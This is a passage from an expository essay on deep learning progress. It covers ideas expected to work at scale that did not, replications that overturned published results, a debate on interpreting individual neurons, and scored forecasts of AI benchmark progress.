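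The ten-year limit matters as much as the percentage. Someone who became a believer in 1998, after seeing LeCun's network read handwriting, would have waited 14 years to be proved right about photographs. Someone who joined in 2010 would have seen older methods win the first two ImageNet contests, and by then Li herself was wondering whether her bet had failed. Even Sutton, who had hoped for decades that simple general methods would win, told Patel he was surprised by how well AlphaGo and AlphaZero worked, and by how well language models worked, because language had seemed different. Yamashita's forecast for Go was within about a year, but he made it by measuring how fast programs were improving, not from the rule alone.

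## Ideas that were expected to succeed at scale and did not

Sutton's rule is to prefer general learning methods, but it doesn't predict which of them will work. Several that leading researchers expected to matter have had little impact. Most papers claim some improvement, so an idea counts as a failed expectation only if it had prominent backing or wide use, somebody claimed that it would help generally, and it later did worse than an alternative in a fair test or clearly fell out of use. Each judgment also needs a date, because abandoned ideas sometimes come back.

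### Five ideas with prominent backing

Layer-by-layer pretraining helped revive interest in deep networks. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a network one layer at a time on unlabelled data, so that each layer learned to model the output of the layer below, and then adjusted the whole network together. The method looked promising because deep networks that started from random parameters often trained badly, and unlabelled data was plentiful. In 2011 Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio found that networks could do as well without pretraining if they had enough labelled data and used units that output zero for any negative input. AlexNet's developers left pretraining out in 2012 to simplify their experiments, although they wrote that they expected it to help. By 2014 the leading image networks did not use it. Language models still pretrain on unlabelled text,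 but they train all their layers at once.

Capsule networks were Hinton's attempt to replace standard image networks, which he thought threw away too much information about where things are. In the 2017 version, by Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton, each unit outputs a list of numbers that describes a part of an object, including its position and angle. Units for parts send predictions to units for whole objects, and the connection strengthens where the predictions agree. This worked very well on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10 an ensemble of seven capsule networks got 10.6% of images wrong, about the same as ordinary networks had years earlier. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter et al., 2023) reports that nobody had made the design work on reasonably large datasets despite major efforts. It also reports that the trained networks don't build the tree of parts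 and wholes that motivated the design, so as of 2023 nobody had really tested that idea.

DeepMind's Neural Turing Machine (2014) and its successor, the differentiable neural computer (2016), gave a network a separate table of numbers that it could learn to read and write. They learned to copy and sort sequences, and the later version could plan routes on the London Underground. Its developers claimed it could solve structured problems that networks without such a memory could not. But training was fragile, and in 2018 Mark Collier and Joeran Beel reported that the public implementations were unstable or fell short of the published results. The simpler transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and learns only which records to read. By 2020 the leading language models had no writable memory of this kind.

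Architecture search was supposed to replace the people who design networks. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others, and tested 12,800 designs on 800 graphics chips. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar compared such searches with picking designs at random from the same set of possible designs. Their random search reached an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, against 2.76% for DARTS, a leading search method, and it beat the published search methods on a small language-modelling benchmark. Much of the performance therefore came from the set of possible designs, which people had defined. Although the 2019 result cast doubt on the search algorithms, some of the designs they found were good, and engineers kept using search to fit networks to phones.

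The lottery ticket hypothesis, proposed by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin in 2018, made it seem possible to train much smaller networks from the start. They trained a network, deleted its smallest parameters, reset the rest to their original random values and trained again. On small image tasks, networks with 10% to 20% of the parameters, or even fewer, matched the full one. But finding these smaller networks, called "winning tickets", required training the full network first, usually several times. In 2019 Trevor Gale, Erich Elsen and Sara Hooker found that in a large image network and a transformer, the reset networks did worse than ones pruned gradually during training. Frankle's team later recovered the effect in larger networks by resetting the parameters to their values from early in training, rather than their original values. The team also tested methods that choose the small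 network before any training, and all did worse than pruning after training. By 2021 researchers had learned something about training from the hypothesis, but it had not reduced the computation that training required.

### Retests of transformer designs

These five cases are famous, which makes them a poor guide to how often ideas fail. Retests of many ideas at once are more informative. Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase at Google. They kept the training settings fixed and tried to match each variant to the baseline in either parameters or computation. Each model pretrained on about 34 billion tokens and was then tested on language understanding, summarisation and question answering, with translation as a separate test. A selection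 of the results shows the range:

| Change | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223 | 3.50 | 1.838 |
| SwiGLU activation | 223 | 3.53 | 1.789 |
| RMS normalisation | 223 | 3.68 | 1.821 |
| Switch Transformer | 1,100 | 3.18 | 1.758 |
| Product key memory | 421 | 0.25 | 1.798 |
| Evolved Transformer | 217 | 3.09 | 1.863 |
| Universal Transformer | 84 | 0.88 | 2.053 |

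"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" (2021) tested proposed changes to the Transformer and reported the surprising result that most brought no meaningful gain. The changes that helped were mostly small adjustments, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase used for the tests. The Evolved Transformer, which was found through architecture search, had a higher loss than the original Transformer.

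The fixed settings may have suited the baseline, so the team tried 25 other configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best early loss was 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Other methods might still have improved with tuning, but later practice supports the retest. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, which did well in it, became standard in open language models.

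Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test at Tencent with 19 mostly newer Transformer modifications and 1.2-billion-parameter models. They trained the baseline three times to see how much its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by chance, and got a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six more than two below, and seven in between.

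Testing 19 changes makes false alarms likely. If none had any effect and each had a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 62%

The team corrected for this by multiplying each result's p-value, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance, by 19. A change called QK-Norm was 2.51 standard deviations above the baseline, a p-value of 1.2% before the correction and 23% after it. Only two improvements remained statistically significant. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

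The paper's results are less negative than its title suggests. Seven models, each with a different promising change, finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They were all compared with a single baseline run, so an unusually poor run would make every change look better. But if chance variation is similar at 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, that run would have to be very unlucky to explain the gains. Several of these changes probably do help, by amounts too small for one run at 1.2 billion parameters to confirm. The ranking did not hold across sizes, since the best of the seven at the smaller size came sixth at the larger one. The retest may also have been unfair to hyper-connections, which add extra routes between layers, because the shared codebase couldn't support part of the original design.

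### Claims of faster training

*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested six methods meant to train the same model with less computation, giving each 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single graphics chip. Some copied or skipped layers, some selected the most useful training examples, and two, Lion and Sophia, were new optimisers, the rules that turn the slope of the loss into changes to the parameters. After 24 hours, none improved on the baseline in later tasks. Layer stacking, which trains a shallow network and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, raised one score from 34.2 to 38.9 with a 6-hour budget. With 24 hours, it scored 38.9 again, while the baseline reached 39.5.

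Kaddour and colleagues traced many of the original claims to the timing of the comparison. Models do best at the end of a run, once the step size has shrunk almost to zero. Suppose a new method and the baseline are both scheduled for 100,000 steps, which take the new method 12 hours and the baseline 16. If they are compared at 12 hours, the baseline's step size is still too large. The baseline might have done just as well if its schedule had been set to finish at 12 hours.

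Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined optimisers in more depth in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. AdamW, the usual choice, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Newer optimisers such as Muon treat a layer's parameters as a matrix. Muon splits the proposed update into independent directions and gives them all roughly the same strength, which keeps a few strong directions from dominating. For example, directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 would both be set to about 1.

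The team compared 11 optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, measuring

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimiser needs

Earlier papers on new optimisers had mostly claimed that they trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the step size in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a carefully tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. They predicted, by extrapolating from 16 runs, that the optimiser Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

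### Disagreement over the shrinking gains

Other experiments soon suggested that the speed-up might not have to shrink as models grow. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived rules for adjusting each optimiser's settings with model size. Muon and two related optimisers kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when these rules were used, but quickly lost it otherwise. Wen's team had also extrapolated its settings from smaller models, but it checked them with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW. It may therefore have tuned the other optimisers less well at that size, the largest it tested.

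Small errors in tuning matter because loss changes slowly with computing power. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, as some estimates suggest, lowering it by 2% takes roughly 40% to 50% more computation. A poor choice of step size can easily cancel the benefit of that much extra computation.

Wen himself helped to revise the 2025 result. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), his team introduced Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix W and of each update u:

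W ← R × normalise( W − ηR × normalise(u) )

Muon with Hyperball, which keeps each weight matrix at its starting size, was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. However, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to step size. With ordinary Muon, the weights grow during training, so each step changes them by a smaller proportion. Hyperball keeps that proportion close to the planned schedule. If this explanation is right, better scheduling might give ordinary Muon much of the same gain.

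Evidence from larger models also counts against the prediction that Muon would fall behind. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters at Nvidia and found that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. Their largest comparison did not isolate the effect of the optimizer, because the Muon run also used twice as many tokens per update and increased that number gradually. The Muon model scored higher on programming but lower on mathematics. At 30 billion parameters, with the same number of tokens per update, Muon still had the lower loss. These models had a different design and far more data than the 7-billion-parameter case in Wen's extrapolation, so they don't test that forecast directly, but they do show that it should not be generalized to all large models.

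### Why small-scale gains disappear

Some apparent gains came from a badly tuned baseline or a comparison made too early in training. Others, as the layer-stacking results seem to show, are real but save a roughly fixed amount of training time, so they matter less in longer runs. Saving three hours halves a six-hour run but shortens a 600-hour run by only 0.5%.

Hardware can also cancel a gain. Deleting 80% of a network's parameters leaves zeros scattered through its matrices, and ordinary graphics chips save little time by skipping them. Paul Barham and Michael Isard at Google reported in 2019 that capsule networks ran poorly on chips and software built for a few standard operations. In Narang's retest, the product key memory improved the loss but ran at a fourteenth of the baseline's speed because the software handled it inefficiently. AdamW is easier to spread across chips than Muon because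 it treats every parameter separately, which lets engineers divide the work however they like. Muon needs whole matrices, so Khona's team had to write a new system that assigns complete layers to chips.

A method may also become unstable as models grow. When SOAP, another matrix-based optimiser, was used to train a 621-million-parameter model, the loss oscillated but then settled. At 8 billion parameters, the same flaw ruined the run. Khona and colleagues traced the flaw to SOAP's use of outdated information about the slope of the loss and fixed it by updating that information at every step. The repaired version slightly outperformed Muon in a 30-billion-parameter model.

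Sometimes a simpler method removes the need for the idea, as better units did for layer-by-layer pretraining and transformers did for writable memory.

### Ideas that came back

Small experiments can also understate an idea's value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most innovations in language models improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, while a few large changes whose benefits depend on scale account for most of the progress. At 2023 levels of computing power, switching from an older recurrent design to the transformer made up 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale.

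Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest example of an idea that was later revived. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in computation. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google built a version with up to 137 billion parameters, but the later models GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM all used every parameter for every token. "Switch Transformers", which introduced a simplified mixture of experts, attributed the slow uptake to complexity, unstable training and the overhead of moving data between chips.

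Narang's retest was a better guide to later models. In it, the Switch Transformer had the lowest final loss of all the variants, with about the same computation as the baseline. DeepSeek later used a mixture of experts for V3, the base of R1-Zero. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with Muon that has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

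## Replications and fair comparisons that overturned published results

Researchers in other parts of deep learning have run retests like the one Narang's team ran on transformer designs, and found three kinds of problems. Sometimes another team can't reproduce the published number. Sometimes the number is right, but the new method loses its advantage once the older methods are tuned as carefully. Sometimes the result holds, but the explanation for it is wrong. A paper can have one of these problems without the others. For example, the refit of DeepMind's Chinchilla formula changed the published constants but not the main advice.

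### Getting the same result again

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to implement the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984. He wrote all the code himself and excluded any paper if he had seen its code before he managed to reproduce it. In general, he counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims. He was lenient about very large speed-ups, accepting a 300-fold speed-up when a paper claimed 700-fold. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

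The year of publication made no difference, so Raff remarks that machine learning either has no reproducibility crisis or has had one for decades. Success was also not significantly related to whether the authors released their code. It was related to whether the paper gave its settings, whether the authors answered his emails and, above all, how many times he had to read the paper to implement it.

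The other 36.5% of papers, which Raff failed to reproduce, are not necessarily wrong, because an unclear description or a mistake by Raff could also have caused a failure. The papers also aren't a random sample, because he chose topics that interested him.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, applied a different standard to deep learning programs that recommend products, films or articles. They found 18 relevant papers from four leading conference series between 2015 and 2018. To count as reproducible, a paper needed working code from its authors and at least one available dataset. They wrote to the authors where necessary and waited 30 days. Only seven (39%) qualified. Raff did not need the authors' code, so this result doesn't show that recommender research is less reliable than the papers he chose.

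### Equal tuning

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues then compared the seven reproducible neural methods with much simpler ones, such as recommending items that similar users chose. They tried 35 settings for each simple method and used the published settings for the neural ones. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

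One of the six was the Collaborative Memory Network, published in 2018. The test hides one item that each user chose and checks whether the program puts it among its top five recommendations:

| Method | CiteULike-a | Pinterest | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 18.0% | 16.7% | 54.3% |
| Similar items | 81.2% | 69.7% | 38.2% |
| Random walk between users and items | 82.3% | 70.2% | 35.1% |
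| Collaborative Memory Network | 80.7% | 68.7% | 42.0% |

On Epinions, the network beat every simple personalised method but performed much worse than a list of the most popular items, a comparison the original paper did not include. A few items account for much of the activity in that dataset, and the network tended to recommend popular items.

Weak comparisons can persist because researchers often compare a new neural method only with earlier neural methods. Beating those methods proves little if they never beat a well-tuned simple one. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12 reproducible neural methods. The results apply to public research datasets, and companies with far more data might see a different ranking.

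Unequal tuning can make a new method look better than an equally good old one. Suppose that, for both methods, each setting a researcher tries gives a score drawn from the same bell curve. On average, the best of 5 scores will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it. A team that tries 50 settings for its own method and 5 for the old one will therefore tend to report a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations.

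A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Researchers had proposed many new loss functions for GANs by 2017, when *Are GANs Created Equal?*, by Lucic, Kurach and colleagues at Google, compared seven using the same network design, four datasets and the same search over settings. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and the team found no evidence that any consistently beat a loss from the original 2014 GAN paper. Which loss looked best could depend on how many settings the researchers tried. The result shows that the new losses contributed less to progress in image generation than their inventors thought. It doesn't show that the progress was illusory, because the team held the network design fixed.

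Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for recognising faces or finding products. Papers had reported large improvements over many years, but *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), by Kevin Musgrave and colleagues, found that the improvements were marginal at best when the methods were compared under equal conditions. Some papers had paired their new method with a stronger network than the older methods used, and some had used the test set to decide when to stop training.

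In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that chance can make one reinforcement learning method seem better than another even when the two are identical. They repeatedly trained one algorithm on a simulated robot, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. When they split the runs into two groups and averaged each, the results differed enough to look as if they came from two different algorithms.

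### Reasoning models under standard conditions

The same problem returned after DeepSeek published R1. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested small reasoning models, many of which other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If its scores follow a bell curve, two runs would differ by at least 10 points about one time in seven. Moving a model to a different computer cluster could also change its score by up to 8 points.

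Many of the reported gains were no larger than this noise. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported improvements of 10% to 15% over the distilled model. In the retest, the three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, and none was significantly better than the model they started from. Some other models improved on AIME 2024 but much less on AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting to the older test. Among the variants of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only DeepScaleR showed solid gains. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 30.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 22.3% for the original model on the 2025 test.

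Reinforcement learning helped more when it started from models that had not been through distillation. In one case, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 51.7% to 73.5% on MATH-500. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 74.7%, and even random rewards had raised a larger Qwen model's score on that benchmark. The gains from distillation held up better. OpenThinker, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, scored 26.0% on AIME 2025, while the instruction-tuned Qwen model of that size scored 7.3%.

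These results cast doubt on particular recipes for small models, but not on outcome rewards in general. R1-Zero gained more than 55 points on AIME 2024, which is far too much for noise to explain.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the trained models' answers had lost variety. But they allowed at most ten attempts per problem, while Yue's team had seen base models overtake trained ones after tens or hundreds. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, which fits Yue's results.

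### Why small tests exaggerate

Averaging ten runs reduces the luck in how a model answers, but not the luck in which questions are on the test. A test with too few questions has low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real improvement. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 500 questions. Suppose a new model really is 2 percentage points better than an old one, and the two get the same result on 90% of questions. On average, they will differ on 50 questions, with only the new model right on 30 and only the old one right on 20.

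The usual test, McNemar's, ignores the questions on which the models agree. If b is the number that only the new model gets right and c the number that only the old one does, it calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and counts the difference as significant at the 5% level if χ² is above 3.84. Here the expected outcome gives 10² / 50 = 2.0, so a typical experiment would miss the improvement. With 50 disagreements, the new model would have to win by at least 32 to 18, an apparent gain of 2.8 points. Every significant result would then exaggerate the true gain of 2 points.

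Card and colleagues simulated the experiment many times and found that it would detect the improvement only about 25% of the time, and that the significant results would exaggerate it 1.9-fold on average. With 2,000 questions, the detection rate rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to 1.1-fold. A team that retests a significant result from the small test should therefore expect roughly half the published gain, even if nobody made a mistake.

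Some of the field's standard tests were too small to reliably detect typical improvements. SST-2, which tests whether models can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, had 1,821 test sentences. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would need to beat the best existing one by 1.02 points to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, but papers that claimed a record had improved the score by only 0.57 points on average. Larger tests had more statistical power. The team estimated that 46% of the comparisons they studied had adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test.

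### Results that outlived their explanations

Batch normalisation is a technique that still works although its original explanation has failed. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced it in 2015. For each unit in a network, it rescales the values across a batch of training examples:

new value = (value − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The network then learns how far to stretch and shift the result. With this change, an image network reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy thought this worked because batch normalisation steadies each layer's inputs, which would otherwise keep changing as the earlier layers learn.

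In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping each layer's inputs steady. They added noise after the normalisation, with an average and spread that changed at every step. This made the layers' inputs less steady than in a network without batch normalisation, which should have ruined training if the old explanation were right. Instead, the network trained almost as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. The team proposed that the technique makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change, so larger steps are safe. The results gave engineers no reason to stop using it.

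A dispute about individual neurons, the units inside a network's layers, is less settled. Anthropic (2023) described the standard view that neurons are a poor unit for understanding a network because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept across several neurons, and unrelated concepts share neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

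In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped produce. One example, from 2019, was a car detector whose signal seemed to be hidden among dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were interpretable, but after design changes that kept the network's size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

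Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable. The two figures come from different models and tools, so the gap doesn't measure how wrong the older view was. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata treats these as related offshoots rather than an arbitrary mixture. He describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

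Other evidence supports this. Months earlier, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's calculations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert networks of a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire on a passage, compared with random text. But Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons mix unrelated jobs.

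Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Earlier researchers may therefore have been right that neurons respond to unrelated inputs but wrong to conclude that neurons are uninterpretable.

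The first outside check gave mixed results. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone tracing a calculation in the largest model would therefore still have a great many neurons to examine. The test measures how many neurons matter, not how many functions each has, and the group has not yet tested the 90% figure.

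Neurons cannot yet fully replace trained tools either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As of early December 2026, the claim that neurons are too mixed to interpret looks wrong, though superposition remains possible for some of them.

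### Correcting a count of surprises

Anyone who counts surprises from published papers will include some errors, and surprising results are especially likely to be errors. Suppose researchers give a proposed method a certain probability of working and then test it at the 5% significance level. A method with no effect has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. The share of significant improvements that are real is then

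(prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × 0.025)

where the prior is the probability they gave beforehand, assuming it was well calibrated:

| Prior | Power | Share of significant improvements that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 97% |
| 50% | 25% | 91% |
| 5% | 80% | 63% |
| 5% | 25% | 34% |

If a method expected to have a 5% chance of working does work, the result carries 4.3 bits of surprise. But when the only evidence is one small test like Card's, two out of three such surprising results will be false, even before accounting for unequal tuning.

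The opposite error is harder to notice because people seldom recheck results they expected. Deep learning had already succeeded with images and speech when neural recommenders seemed to beat older methods between 2015 and 2018, so a count made in 2018 would have listed the recommenders as expected successes. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues wrote that they found the reversal somewhat surprising. A corrected count would therefore add a surprise in 2019 for experiments run years earlier. The failure rate of six in seven may not apply to expected successes elsewhere, because the team chose a field where earlier work had already raised doubts.

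## Recorded forecasts of AI progress

Estimating how many surprising improvements are real requires assuming that the probabilities researchers gave beforehand were well calibrated. Forecasting tournaments and surveys can test that assumption because they record people's probabilities before anyone knows the outcome. Most of their questions about AI are about when something will happen or how high a benchmark score will be by a certain date.

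### How to score a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, many tournaments use the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 8.6% to something that then happened scores (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, while one who said 50% scores 0.25. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

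q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging.

When a question asks for a number, forecasters assign probabilities to the possible values. The result's percentile is the share of probability they placed below it. A well-calibrated forecaster's results are spread evenly across the percentiles, so a tenth fall below the 10th and one in twenty above the 95th. A single result above the 95th percentile is therefore only weak evidence of a bad forecast. On two independent questions, a well-calibrated forecaster would see both results land above the 95th percentile once in 400 times.

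Percentiles don't reward precision, so a forecaster who always gives a very wide range can be well calibrated and still be no help. The logarithmic score rewards both calibration and precision by comparing the probability a forecaster put near the actual result with the probability a flat forecast would have put there. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, a flat forecast puts 1% on each point. If a forecaster puts 5% on each point from 70 to 80 and spreads the other half of the probability evenly over the rest, they score log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits more than the flat forecast when the result is 75, and 0.85 bits less when it is 40.

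### The MATH benchmark in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, whose group had created a benchmark of competition problems called MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind made the predictions, competing for prize money. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH, and they predicted 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1% and models reached about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than they predicted on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on recognising images altered to fool a network, but neither result was far outside the range they had thought plausible.

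Some of the error on MATH was bad luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model trained further on mathematical text and released on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. The 50.3% was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

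Steinhardt thinks most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded predictions from them, only impressions, such as a remark that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The forecasters had very little to extrapolate from, since the benchmark was new and its few results predated chain-of-thought prompting. They could have looked at other young benchmarks, though, such as LAMBADA, where the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

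In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, and the Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the MMLU result. Most of the sources of improvement Steinhardt had predicted did contribute, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text. Two good results can't establish that someone is well calibrated, but they show that a person who had been surprised in 2022 could make reasonable forecasts for the following year.

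Forecasts on a larger set of questions were less one-sided. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy. Each question drew between 25 and 100 forecasters, who were competing for prizes. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, with no sign of overall bias. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution. The average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so those overestimates have little bearing on AI.

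### The 2022 tournament and olympiad gold

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They forecast individually and then tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities they gave to what later happened on four AI questions. The surprisals in this table follow from those probabilities:

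| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Surprisal, experts | Surprisal, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.2 bits | 3.4 bits |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 2.0 bits | 3.8 bits |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.2 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.5 bits | 5.4 bits |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | | |

The same improvements in language models helped with all four questions, so the results are better read as one large surprise than as four separate ones. If the questions had been independent, the experts would have given this combination of results a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000.

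The superforecasters' first answers, from around July 2022, put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, apparently because many of them had not heard about Minerva. By June 2023 the best score was 69.6%. They raised their forecasts during the tournament but still gave low odds to the actual results. The olympiad question concerned the hardest school mathematics competition, which requires full proofs. A model that solved half of a set of school competition problems was still far from writing those proofs, and both groups expected this to take much longer than it did.

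The experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 tournament questions resolved so far. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. For example, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the following year. The 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior: 73% reported some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. They were also unusually bullish. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were as follows:

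| Question | Latest value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
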